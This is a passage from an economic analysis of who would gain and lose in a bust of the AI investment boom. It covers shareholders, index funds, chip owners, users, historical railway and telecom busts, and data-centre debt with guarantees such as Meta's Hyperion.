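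Older families also gained more from the rise. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest age group, helped by share prices, while the youngest families' wealth fell between 2022 and 2025. The S&P 500 ended 2022 at about 3,840 and closed at 7,237 on 23 November 2026. Even if it then fell by a fifth, someone who had held an index fund throughout would be about 50% ahead, before dividends. People who moved their savings into shares shortly before retiring are most at risk, but they cannot be identified from national averages.

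### How index funds bring savers in late

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500, usually in proportion to each company's market value. Nobody at the fund decides whether a share is worth its price. When a company joins the list, every fund that tracks the list has to buy its shares.

Anthropic went public on 19 November at a value of $1.5 trillion (FitzGerald, 2026, *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion*). Before an offering like this, a company's shares belong mainly to its founders, employees and early investors. The company keeps the money from any new shares it sells. Early holders realise gains only when they sell their own shares, and insiders usually agree to wait some months before doing so. An offering makes it easier for early holders to sell, but the transfer of their shares to new investors can take years.

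How soon savers own Anthropic shares depends on which index their fund tracks. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, and more than $800 billion of investment products track that index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gave 11 December as the likely date for the Russell 1000, a broader list of large companies. Funds that track the S&P 500 cannot buy the shares until late 2027 at the earliest. Under the common scenario, that delay would help their savers, because the funds would buy after the price had fallen.

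Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, compares index funds to force-fed geese. The Nasdaq's fast lane, which SpaceX was the first to use, admits a very large company after 15 trading days instead of the traditional year or more. Because the date is public, traders can buy the shares beforehand and sell them to the funds at a higher price. That criticism is fair, but the sums are small for each saver. If the funds buy $6 billion of Anthropic shares, someone with $10,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund will own about $75 of them and would lose $30 if they fell 40%. Under JPMorgan's higher estimate of more than $12 billion in purchases, which Parekh cites, the loss would be about $60. The funds also have to sell other shares to make room, many of them in technology companies, so the saver's total exposure to AI may hardly change.

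A 40% fall would reduce Anthropic's value by $600 billion. Index funds that had bought $12 billion of shares would bear $4.8 billion of the loss, less than 1%. Early holders would bear most of it if they still owned most of the company. If they had first sold $300 billion of their shares to the public, the buyers would bear $120 billion of the loss. The speed of the fall therefore matters as well as its size, because a quick fall would give early holders less time to sell.

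Workers' monthly retirement contributions buy shares whatever the price, so some of their purchases come late in a boom. Suppose a worker invests the same amount each month while a share rises steadily from $100 to $200. The worker pays about $144 a share on average. If the price then falls 40%, to $120, the worker has lost 17%, compared with a 40% loss for someone who bought only at the top and a 20% gain for someone who bought everything at $100.

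### Who bought and who sold in past bubbles

The 100-share example assumed that early investors sold to savers. Three studies of real bubbles looked at whether experienced investors sold to less experienced ones.

*Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) follows hedge funds, which invest mainly for rich clients and institutions, from 1998 to 2000. It uses the quarterly reports in which large American investment managers list the shares they own. The funds owned proportionally more technology shares than the market as a whole, although in theory such investors should bet against overpriced shares and so bring prices down. They cut their holdings of particular companies before those companies' prices fell, so they gained from much of the rise and avoided much of the fall. The reports omit bets on falling prices, so the funds' full positions may have been different.

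This result probably holds for hedge funds today, because they can still sell quickly and the same reporting rule still applies. It holds less well for founders and early investors, whose holdings are too large to sell without moving the price. It also doesn't show who the buyers were, and many may have been institutions with rich clients of their own.

Greenwood and Nagel (2009), in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, studied the managers of ordinary mutual funds in the same period, using age as a stand-in for experience. Around the peak, younger managers held more technology shares than older managers of similar funds. The younger managers also bought more after prices rose and sold after prices fell. Savers made the effect larger by putting large sums into the younger managers' funds before the peak. Age is an imperfect measure of experience, though, since young managers may also take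 risks to build their careers.

Broad index funds today have no young managers to chase a trend, so this study applies mainly to funds that specialise in AI or technology. Broad index funds do have a milder version of the same problem. As AI companies' share prices rise, the companies become a larger part of the index, and more of each new contribution goes into them.

An and colleagues had the most complete evidence on households because they used official records of Chinese investors' accounts. Small investors lost 250 billion yuan to the biggest ones in 2014–15, about 30% of what each group's accounts were worth at the start. In calmer periods, the gap between the groups' returns was about a tenth as large. This transfer came from when people bought and sold, and is separate from what they lost when prices fell.

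The Chinese result is the least likely to carry over in full to the US. Small investors in China trade a lot on their own account, whereas most American savers hold funds and rarely sell. Goldman Sachs strategist Ben Snider estimated in October that individual investors' share of US trading had fallen to about 9%, from 15%, as Ehsan reports. In a frenzy, that share would normally rise. The study is a poor guide for the nurse, but still a good one for people who buy individual AI shares through a trading app.

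Working out who sold to whom between 2023 and 2026 will require similar account records, because the Fed's accounts cover whoever is in each wealth group in a given quarter and do not follow the same households over time.

### Does a crash reduce inequality?

A fall in share prices can reduce wealth inequality because the rich own most of the shares and so lose most. In the common scenario, leaving out pensions, the top 1%'s share of household wealth falls from 32.5% to about 31.7%. That is a small drop from a level that has never been higher since the Fed's records began in 1989. The bottom half's share rises from 2.3% to 2.4%, but only because richer households lose a larger proportion of their wealth. People in the bottom half are still $700 poorer on average.

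The dot-com crash also suggests that the effect doesn't last. In early 1998 the average household in the top 0.1% was 6.5 times as rich as one in the rest of the top 1%, according to Osmonbekov. The ratio was about 5 in early 2003, after the crash, but had climbed back to 6.3 by late 2007. It is now 7.7, the highest on record.

Inequality can also rise in a crash if the damage spreads beyond shares. The bottom half's share of wealth peaked at 4.1% in 1992 and fell below 1% after the housing crash, because homes were its main asset. A reversal in AI investment would hit share prices first and might leave house prices alone. But if companies laid people off and families had to sell homes or use up their savings, the bottom half could lose a larger part of its wealth than the top. Share losses therefore reduce inequality slightly, but the downturn as a whole may not.

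### Are retirement savers left with the losses?

Palladino (2026) argues in *Your Retirement Savings Are Fueling the AI Bubble* that working people are funding the boom with their savings and risk being "left holding the bag". She points out that public pension funds have put more of their money into private funds, which finance data centres, and that 401(k) accounts may now invest in them too.

This is wrong about who loses the most money. Even with retirement accounts included, the bottom 90% of households would bear about $1.6 trillion of the $8.9 trillion loss, or 18%. Palladino's $15 trillion figure for private workers' retirement accounts is the amount that could go into private funds, not the amount already there. Her argument is stronger for debt than for shares, because the Fed's share data cannot show what private funds have lent, and savers may not know either.

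Her argument about who can sell is stronger. A hedge fund can sell in an afternoon, and an early investor can sell once the waiting period ends, while a worker with a target-date fund goes on buying every month. So savers are likely to lose a disproportionate share of any transfer, even if the rich lose more in total. But savers would bear most of the losses on shares only if early holders sold them a very large part of the AI companies before prices fell. In Anthropic's case, the public would have to own more than half of the company, about $750 billion of shares at its listing price, but index funds are about to buy $6 billion to $12 billion.

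## Working out who profits from computing capacity, before and after a bust

Share prices reflect guesses about future profits, and AI's profits depend on computing capacity, meaning the chips, the buildings that house them and the power that runs them. One company may make a chip, another own it and a third rent it to run a chatbot. A bust affects each of them differently, and people who only use the chatbot may come out ahead. The companies' own profits and losses are already included in the table's rows for shareholders and lenders.

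### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. It measures capacity in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022, and that about three-quarters of Google's share consists of chips it designed. The other four companies rely mostly on Nvidia. Epoch AI notes from Nvidia's disclosures that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. The ownership figures are estimates from company reports and analysts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

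Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI mostly rents its chips under long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI estimates that the top developers together still use only a minority of the world's AI capacity, though their share may grow a lot within a few years.

The length of a rental contract determines who bears the loss when demand falls. Suppose a developer rents chips for five years. If its sales collapse in the second year, it still owes the rent, and its investors bear the loss until its money runs out. If sales collapse in the sixth year instead, the contract has already ended, so the loss falls on the owner, who must find a new tenant for old chips.

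### The latest results

Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026), or 56 cents on every dollar of sales. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Other developers may be much closer to breaking even, since OpenAI has an unusually large number of users who pay nothing.

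Nvidia earns its profit when it sells a chip. The chip's owner and the developer who rents it still have to earn theirs over the following years. The hyperscalers report healthy profits from all their businesses combined, but most of them spend more cash than they take in. Neoclouds have no advertising or software business to fall back on. Deutscher reported that shares in Nebius and Iren, two of CoreWeave's competitors, each fell 11% on 4 December, the day after news broke that OpenAI had missed a sales target.

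OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion combines subscription sales with a yearly projection of recent usage, so it reflects a few recent weeks and could fall as quickly as it rose. Nvidia's profit figure could also change, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, is examining possible accounting issues.

### How circular financing distorts the figures

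Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a neocloud, and the neocloud spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, and it owns $10 billion of shares in the neocloud. But the only cash it has received is its own, and it has spent $3 billion making the chips. If the neocloud does well, the shares may be worth more than $10 billion and the profit was real. If the neocloud fails, the chip maker writes off the shares and is $3 billion worse off, despite having reported a $7 billion profit.

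Lichtenberg reports that ECB researchers argue such deals inflate the expected revenue of both the chip maker and the cloud provider. The bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, thinks they obscure how much customers really want. One correction is to subtract from a supplier's sales whatever it has lent to its customers or invested in them. Croucher reports that Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support. This may reduce the distortion, but it will also reduce sales to customers who cannot pay without the support.

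Companies that invest in AI developers can report profits from them without making a sale. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and their "other income" includes gains from revaluing those stakes. If Anthropic's value rose by $500 billion, a company that owned 10% of it would record a gain of $50 billion. If Anthropic's value fell 40% from its $1.5 trillion listing value, the same company would record a loss of $60 billion. Operating profit excludes these gains and losses, so it is a better guide to what a hyperscaler earns from its computing capacity.

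### How the assumed life of a chip changes a profit

Depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment, depends on how many years the owner expects the equipment to last. Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips with $8 billion of borrowed money at 10% interest. It collects $4 billion a year in rent and pays $1 billion in running costs and $0.8 billion in interest, which leaves $2.2 billion in cash however long it expects the chips to last. If it assumes six years, it deducts $1.67 billion a year and reports a profit of about $0.5 billion. If it assumes four years, it deducts $2.5 billion and reports a loss of $0.3 billion.

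The risk of assuming a longer life is that the chips may stop earning money after four years. The neocloud would then still have $3.3 billion of their cost on its books and would have to write it off at once, which would mean it had overstated its profits in each of those four years.

Nobody knows yet how long the current chips will earn a good rent. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, and by the start of 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That shows how fast buyers of new chips switch to newer models, but it is weaker evidence about old chips, many of which remain in use for years under contracts like OpenAI's. An owner will keep an old chip running as long as the rent covers the electricity and upkeep, so a chip can be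 in constant use and never earn back its price.

### What users gain

Consumer surplus, the value users get above the price they pay, is hard to measure because few people record what a service is worth to them. Economists often ask instead what it would cost to get the same result another way.

Economic historians have measured passengers' gains from railways using the "social saving", the extra amount people would have had to pay to make the same journeys without trains, including the value of their time. In *Time is Money*, Leunig (2006) calculated it for rail passengers in England and Wales from 1843 to 1912. He assumed that third-class passengers would otherwise have walked, because many had never been able to afford a coach. One railway manager described handloom weavers who had to go into Manchester once a week and each saved at least half a day by taking the train. By 1912 the social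 saving was 14% of national income, of which 10 percentage points came from time saved and 4 from lower fares.

The social saving overstates the gain, because people would have travelled less without trains. Leunig put passengers' consumer surplus at 6% of national income. The size of the overstatement depends on how strongly demand responds to price. In the simplest case, where people spend the same total whatever the price, the gain is the social saving multiplied by ln *r* ÷ (*r* − 1), where *r* is the old price divided by the new one. Suppose a business pays an AI service $1 each to summarise 100 documents, and a person would charge $4 each. The social saving is $300, but the business would have ordered only 25 summaries at $4, so the gain under this formula is $139.

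The same approach can give a rough figure for AI. The nurse in the earlier example pays $20 a month for a chatbot worth $35 to her. If all of OpenAI's customers were like her, they would gain $37.5 billion a year on its $50 billion of revenue, and users of the free version would gain more. No survey supports that ratio of value to price, so the figure only shows how large the row for AI users could be.

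Investors are paying for part of this gain. If the nurse's chatbot costs $30 a month to supply and she pays $20, $10 of her $15 gain comes from the company's shareholders. Once they stop covering the loss, the company has to raise its price or cut its costs. If the price rises to $30, she keeps $5 of the gain, and at $40 she cancels. So a bust could hurt users, unless it also makes computing cheaper.

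### Why innovators keep so little

Companies can rarely capture most of the value of their inventions. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised*, Nordhaus (2005) estimated that American producers captured only a tiny fraction of the benefits of new technology between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

Nordhaus's method starts from equations that link innovation to profit. When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, it can lower its price, which benefits the customer, or keep the price up and earn a wider margin. If it cuts the cost of a product from $10 to $6 and its price from $10 to $6.20, it keeps 20 cents of the $4 saving, or 5%. That share shrinks as rivals copy the cheaper process. If innovators had kept most of their savings, American profits would have risen far more than they did as productivity grew. Nordhaus applied this reasoning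 to all businesses outside farming and to the major industries separately.

He blamed the 1990s bubble in technology shares on what he called the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold may work out his fortune at today's gold price, forgetting that the price will collapse once he starts selling. An investor makes the same mistake by multiplying the work AI could do by what people now charge for it.

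AI could be an exception. Five companies own most of the capacity, and a new rival needs tens of billions of dollars to catch up, so competition may take longer to push prices down. Nordhaus's result is also an average over half a century and the whole economy, and some companies surely kept much more. But several developers already sell similar models, and large customers can avoid Nvidia's margins by designing their own chips, as Google has. Because the record is so one-sided, the burden of proof lies with investors who expect AI companies to keep a large part of the value. If the usual pattern holds, AI's owners could lose money even if it is worth a great deal to its users.

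### Who gains when the spending stops

On Saturday 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in the development of AI models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon backed him. Share prices the following Monday gave an early indication of which companies investors thought a slowdown would help or hurt. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that by mid-morning Nvidia had fallen more than 3%, Intel, AMD and Marvell 5% to 6%, and an index of chip makers almost 6%. Neoclouds and Amazon also fell, Amazon by about 1.6%, while Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%.

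Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the hyperscalers could simply stop adding data centres and "digest what they have". Amazon did something similar with warehouses after the pandemic, and its cash flow surged. The hyperscaler in the earlier example took in $100 billion a year and spent $130 billion on data centres, so it was $30 billion short. If it halves its spending to $65 billion, it has $35 billion left over. Its reported profit hardly changes at first, because it is still depreciating equipment it bought in previous years.

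The same decision would badly hurt the chip maker. If AI investment halved in the common scenario, Nvidia's quarterly revenue would also roughly halve, to $57.9 billion. Its costs, including tax, are now about $50.5 billion a quarter. If half of those costs fell in proportion to sales and the other half stayed fixed, its quarterly profit would drop by more than two-thirds, from $65.3 billion to about $20 billion.

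One morning's prices are weak evidence. Oil had passed $108 a barrel and the ten-year government bond yield had reached 5%, which could explain why shares fell, but less easily why three of the largest AI spenders rose. Nobody had cut any spending, and Luria doubted the developers would slow down. Analyst Dan Ives thought rivals would use any pause to catch up, so the chips would still sell.

The bigger weakness in the argument is its assumption that customers keep paying. A hyperscaler that stops building because it has enough capacity keeps its revenue and saves its cash, but if it stops because customers are leaving, it is left with empty data centres. Hyperscalers also can't stop at once, because they have already signed leases and purchase contracts that will run for years.

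### Cheap computing after a bust

If builders add too much capacity, rents fall. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 30 cents an hour to run, and the rent then drops to $1. The owners keep the chip running because $1 is still more than 30 cents. A customer that rents 100 hours saves $100 and the owners lose the same $100, so the saving on those hours is a transfer from owners to customers.

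The customer may also rent another 50 hours on chips that would have stood idle. If those hours are worth an average of $1.50 each to the customer, it gains another $25, and the owners earn $35 more than the running costs. The combined $60 is a net gain because nobody else loses it.

People who buy late do well for a different reason, which is that they pay much less for the same chip. Suppose a chip cost $30,000 new and runs for 8,000 hours a year. At $1 an hour it earns $5,600 a year after running costs, so the first owner would need more than five years to get the money back, and the chip may not last that long. Someone who buys it for $9,000 at a bankruptcy sale gets the money back in about 20 months.

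Two earlier busts, in British railways and American telecommunications, show how these gains and losses worked out over a much longer time.

### British railways in the 1840s

Parliament had to approve each new railway in Britain. It sanctioned 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, almost all of it from private investors, when the national government's budget was about £50 million. As a share of the economy, construction spending that year was equivalent to more than $1 trillion in the United States of 2010.

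Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845, and by the end of 1849 the best-known index of their prices had fallen 64%, according to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko 2012). Companies kept building through the slump because they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it for none. In 1850 they still invested more than in any year before 1845. Continued construction is therefore poor evidence that a boom is sound.

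Promoters had told investors that a mile of track would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year, or 10% before running costs. The new lines mostly cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and brought in only £1,000 to £1,500 a year, or 2.5% to 5%. The East Anglian company had planned to spend £8,786 a mile but spent £18,342.

Even so, people used the railways. Between 1844 and 1850 the mileage in service tripled from 2,240 to 6,621, while annual revenue per mile fell from £3,280 to £2,080. Multiplying the two shows that total revenue rose from about £7.3 million to £13.8 million. Customers were spending nearly twice as much, but this was far too little to reward the people who had paid to triple the track.

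The novelist Charlotte Brontë lost money in the British Railway Mania. Her shares, originally £50 each, rose to £120 and then fell to £20, and she wrote that many others were "deprived almost of their daily bread". Stories like hers led to the idea that insiders had fleeced widows and clergymen. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, tested this idea against the lists of people who had promised money to new railways, which Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Women and clergymen promised 1.2% of the capital, merchants 30.7%, and gentlemen, nobles and officers 34.3%. The top 1% of investors provided almost a third. Members of the committees that promoted new lines also put in large sums, and their investments did no better than other people's.

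The 1846 list includes only people who subscribed at least £2,000, so it misses small investors at the height of the boom. Neither list shows who bought shares later, which matters because the original subscribers made the biggest gains, often on the first day of trading. Odlyzko, unlike Campbell and Turner, thinks most of the investors were new to the stock market.

Campbell and Turner could follow later buyers at one company, the Great Western Railway, whose shareholder lists survive for 1843, 1845 and 1848. People who bought during the boom and still held their shares in 1848, and so probably lost money, far outnumbered those who sold in time. Women and inexperienced investors were more likely to be among the losers, and merchants among the winners, but experienced investors bore most of the loss in money. American shareholders today are in much the same position.

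Insiders do not always share the losses. Quinn and Turner (2025) found in *Who Wins and Loses in a Bubble?* that directors and employees of British cycle companies sold many of their shares during the crash of the 1890s bicycle boom.

By 1850 most of the new railway companies had merged, leased their lines to another company or closed. Established railways ended up with most of the track, but not cheaply. According to McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, they carried out most of the expansion themselves, and their profits and dividends collapsed. He argues that they also started the expansion. Campbell and Turner, in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, defend the expansion as a way for established railways to keep rivals off their routes. The hyperscalers face a similar choice, since one that stops building risks losing customers to one that continues.

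Passengers gained most, though it took decades. Britain had more than 13,000 miles of track by 1871, and by 1891 the average person took a train every other week. Many of the passengers who had benefited by 1912 were not yet born when Brontë lost her money.

*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a railway boom in the 1830s, about half as big as the one in the 1840s, that also crashed but whose lines became profitable within a few years. That success encouraged people to invest in the 1840s. Investors today who expect technology shares to recover quickly because they did after earlier falls could be making the same mistake, or they could be right.

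### American telecommunications, 1996–2003

In 1996 Congress opened local telephone service to more competition, just as fibre-optic cable, digital mobile networks and dial-up internet were improving quickly. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They argue that these changes in law and technology made forecasts of the industry's future highly uncertain, and the forecasts proved badly wrong. Share prices, investment and jobs all rose and then fell.

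Telecommunications companies often duplicated each other's networks. Gerena recounts that in Washington, companies laid fibre beside cable that another company had buried the month before, until the mayor suspended the digging. Odlyzko estimates that new long-distance fibre networks in the United States cost around $100 billion.

The telecom industry's shares lost $4 trillion in value worldwide, and its companies had run up more than $1 trillion of debt, according to Noam (2006). Network companies halved their investment, as AI companies do in the common scenario, and the equipment industry collapsed. The telecom industry stabilised in 2004. Nvidia and the suppliers of power and cooling gear are in the position the equipment makers were in then.

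Iridium, a satellite phone company backed by Motorola, invested about $6 billion in its network and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, nine months after its launch. Private investors later bought it for $25 million, according to the Australian site Caslon. Because they paid less than half a cent for each dollar originally invested, the new owners could make a profit on revenue that would not have covered the old owners' interest. Most telecommunications assets probably sold for a much larger share of their original cost.

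O'Trakoun (2025) writes in *Seeing Double* that the investment was not wasted, because internet users benefited once demand caught up with the networks. But that does not justify the duplicate trenches. A second cable in a street is of little use if the first has room for all the traffic, and a cable that goes unused for ten years could have been laid ten years later.

O'Trakoun also compared real construction spending over the first eleven quarters of each boom. In the telecoms boom, spending on communications buildings and lines rose about 8%, from $19.9 billion a year to $21.4 billion. In the AI boom, spending on data centres nearly tripled, from $8.7 billion a year to $25.4 billion. Telecoms construction surged only in 1999, shortly before the bust, whereas data-centre construction grew rapidly almost from the start, so AI companies may be left with more half-finished buildings than telecoms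 companies were if the money runs out early.

### What a data centre is worth five years after a bust

Railway track and optical fibre lasted long enough for demand to grow. A railway that earned little in 1850 could carry the much larger traffic of 1890, and fibre laid in 1999 could carry the video of 2010. An idle chip loses most of its value within a few years because newer chips do the same work using less electricity. The building, the land and the connection to the electricity grid last much longer, so who profits after a bust depends on how much of the money went into chips and how much into these longer-lasting assets.

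Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion, divided as in the table. Suppose also that a bust comes just after it opens and nobody replaces the chips. The figures are invented. One column gives each part's value after five years if another company wants the site, and the other gives its value if nobody does.

| Part | Cost | Value if another company wants the site | Value if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
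| Chips, servers and networking | $600 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | $150 million | $60 million | $15 million |
| Building | $120 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| Power connection | $100 million | $90 million | $0 |
| Land | $30 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| **Total** | $1,000 million | $290 million | $65 million |

Chips are 60% of the cost but about a tenth of the remaining value, which is bad for anyone who lent against them. The power connection is worth nearly as much as it cost if another user needs electricity there, and nothing if no one does. A data centre near a city with a shortage of grid connections is therefore a much safer asset than an identical one built in a remote place for a single tenant.

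Part of the $710 million fall in value would have happened without a bust, because chips wear out in a boom too. Leaving out interest, the owners break even if the data centre earns $710 million after running costs over the five years, or $142 million a year. If nobody wants the site afterwards, they need $187 million a year to break even. If another company is ready to take over, but falling rents cut annual earnings from an expected $240 million to $100 million, the owners lose $210 million instead of gaining $490 million.

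A late buyer can get the long-lasting parts of a data center without paying for the old chips. Everything except the chips cost $400 million and is worth $260 million after five years. If desperate owners sell those parts for $160 million, the sale transfers $100 million from them to the buyer. The buyer can then install new chips and charge less than a competitor that has to build from scratch.

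## Tracing losses on data-centre debt

The late buyer who gets $260 million of buildings and power equipment for $160 million gains at someone else's expense. If the first owners paid for the data centre with their own money, they bear the whole loss. But most owners borrow, and then who bears the loss depends on which lenders the contracts repay first and whether a richer company has promised to cover a shortfall. The loss can fall on people who have never heard of the building, such as savers in a bond fund.

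### How companies borrow for AI

The simplest AI debt is a hyperscaler's own bond. The company borrows from investors, builds data centres and repays the investors from its total earnings. If one data centre fails, the company still owes its bondholders, so its shareholders bear the loss. The hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly with more than five years to run, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Among investment-grade companies outside finance (those that rating agencies think unlikely to default), borrowing for advanced computing made up about 31% of new debt in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg's *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (2026).

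A hyperscaler can also leave the borrowing to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project. In the usual arrangement, according to BIS, a group of investors provides the equity and the vehicle borrows the rest privately. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, and the vehicle repays its lenders out of the rent. If the rent stops, the lenders can take the building, but they can claim from the hyperscaler only what it promised in the lease and in any guarantee. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler takes on an obligation much like debt without recording it as debt.

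Lenders will finance construction of a data centre because a rich tenant has already signed a lease. Under American accounting rules, the tenant records nothing until the building comes into use, so for several years the developer has a large debt backed by a lease commitment that does not appear on the tenant's balance sheet.

Private-credit funds make many of these loans. They raise money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy people and lend it directly, so outsiders have no public market price from which to spot trouble.

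Neoclouds often pledge their chips as security, so the lender's safety depends on whether the loan shrinks faster than the chips lose value. The neocloud in the earlier example borrowed $8 billion to buy $10 billion of chips and had $2.2 billion left in the first year after running costs and interest. If it used all its spare cash to repay the loan, it would owe $5.8 billion after one year and about $3.4 billion after two. If its customers left after one year, the lenders would need the chips to sell for 58% of their original price to be repaid in full, or about 34% if the customers left after two.

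Chip makers sometimes make such loans safer with a residual value guarantee, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Hyperscalers give similar guarantees on buildings.

### Meta's Hyperion project

Hyperion is a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, at a cost of about $27 billion. In October 2025, it moved the project into a joint venture (Meta, 2025). Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% and put in about $7 billion in cash. Meta kept 20% and received about $3 billion, having contributed land and half-finished buildings. The bond manager PIMCO and a few other investors agreed to buy debt that would finance part of Blue Owl's share.

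The $27 billion pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not chips, so the lenders avoid the part that loses value fastest. In the previous section's hypothetical data centre, everything except the chips kept 65% of its cost after five years if another company wanted the site, but only 14% if nobody did. Hyperion is an enormous single-tenant campus in a rural parish, so its lenders had good reason to worry about the lower figure.

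The lease gave them another reason, because it lasts four years, with options to extend, whereas leases of this size typically last at least ten, according to the property news site Bisnow. Meta therefore guaranteed the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and certain conditions are met, it must pay the joint venture a capped sum that depends on the campus's value at the time. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credited this guarantee with starting a bidding war among lenders.

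The bonds carried an A+ rating and yielded 6.58%, according to Lichtenberg. A press report reposted by invest24 put the vehicle's funding at more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity, so equity is about 8% of the total. Blue Owl's 80% share of the building costs is $21.6 billion, which leaves roughly $8 billion of the funding unexplained. That would cover more than four years of interest, so most of it probably goes to interest payments until the rent begins.

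None of this debt appears on Meta's balance sheet. Meta judged that it was not the venture's "primary beneficiary", the party that must include the venture in its own accounts. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, marked that judgement as a key audit matter, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026). Auditors use this label for difficult and important judgements, and it does not mean they found an error. Meta has also recorded no liability for the guarantee, because it considers a payment improbable (Cape Fear Advisors, *How to Read an AI Headline*, 2026).

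Meta published more detail about the guarantee on its next big venture, a $14 billion campus in El Paso, Texas, with the investment manager BlackRock. The financing includes $12.5 billion of debt, and the guarantee has a threshold of about $13 billion that falls over time (Meta, 2026). If Meta leaves and the conditions are met, it pays at most the gap between the campus's value and the threshold. For example, if it leaves while the threshold is still $13 billion and the campus is worth $6 billion, it pays up to $7 billion. The full payment plus the value of the campus would be enough to repay the lenders, who are relying much more on Meta's ability to pay than on the building.

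The guarantee also gives Meta a reason to stay. If four more years of rent cost less than $7 billion, Meta might extend the lease and leave part of the campus idle. The lenders would then lose nothing, and Meta's shareholders would pay for space that Meta did not need.

### Who loses first

Debt contracts set the order in which investors get their money back. Senior lenders come first, followed by junior lenders, who charge more interest for the extra risk. The owners, who put in the equity, get whatever remains.

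Suppose a project costs $10 billion, funded by $1 billion of equity, $2 billion of junior debt and $7 billion of senior debt. The tenant leaves and the project sells for $5 billion. The senior lenders take all $5 billion and lose $2 billion, while the junior lenders and the owners lose everything. If another company had guaranteed up to $3 billion of the debt, the lenders would have $8 billion to share. The senior lenders would get their full $7 billion and the junior lenders would get the remaining $1 billion.

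| | Money put in | Loss without a guarantee | Loss with a $3 billion guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Junior lenders | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Senior lenders | $7 billion | $2 billion | $0 |
| Guarantor | $0 | $0 | $3 billion |
| **Total** | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

The same rule works for any sale price. If *P* is the sale price plus the guarantee payment, in billions of dollars, senior lenders get the smaller of *P* and 7. Junior lenders get the smaller of 2 and whatever is left, and the owners get the rest.

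The terms of the guarantee determine the sale prices at which lenders lose money. If the guarantor must top up the price to $8 billion but never pays more than $3 billion, the senior lenders lose money only if the project sells for less than $4 billion, compared with $7 billion without the guarantee. The junior lenders still need a price of $9 billion to break even, because the guarantor pays nothing once the price reaches $8 billion.

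A guarantee's value depends on the guarantor's finances when it has to pay, and a bust that left a data centre without tenants would also weaken a guarantor that profits from AI investment. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio, where OpenAI is to pay rent. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Nvidia must pay if specified tenants go bankrupt or fail to pay what they owe. The guarantee takes effect as leases begin and declines over 20 years. The full amount is less than two quarters' earnings at Nvidia's latest quarterly profit of $65.3 billion. If AI investment halved, though, Nvidia's profit might drop to about $20 billion a quarter, as the previous section estimated, and the full amount would equal more than five quarters' earnings.

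### One tenant in five

In the common scenario, one data-centre tenant in five leaves early. If lenders put $45 billion into five projects like the one in the table, and the abandoned one sells for half its cost, their loss depends on whether the projects have guarantees. Without guarantees, lenders lose $4 billion, or 8.9%. With guarantees, they lose $1 billion, or 2.2%, and guarantors pay the other $3 billion.

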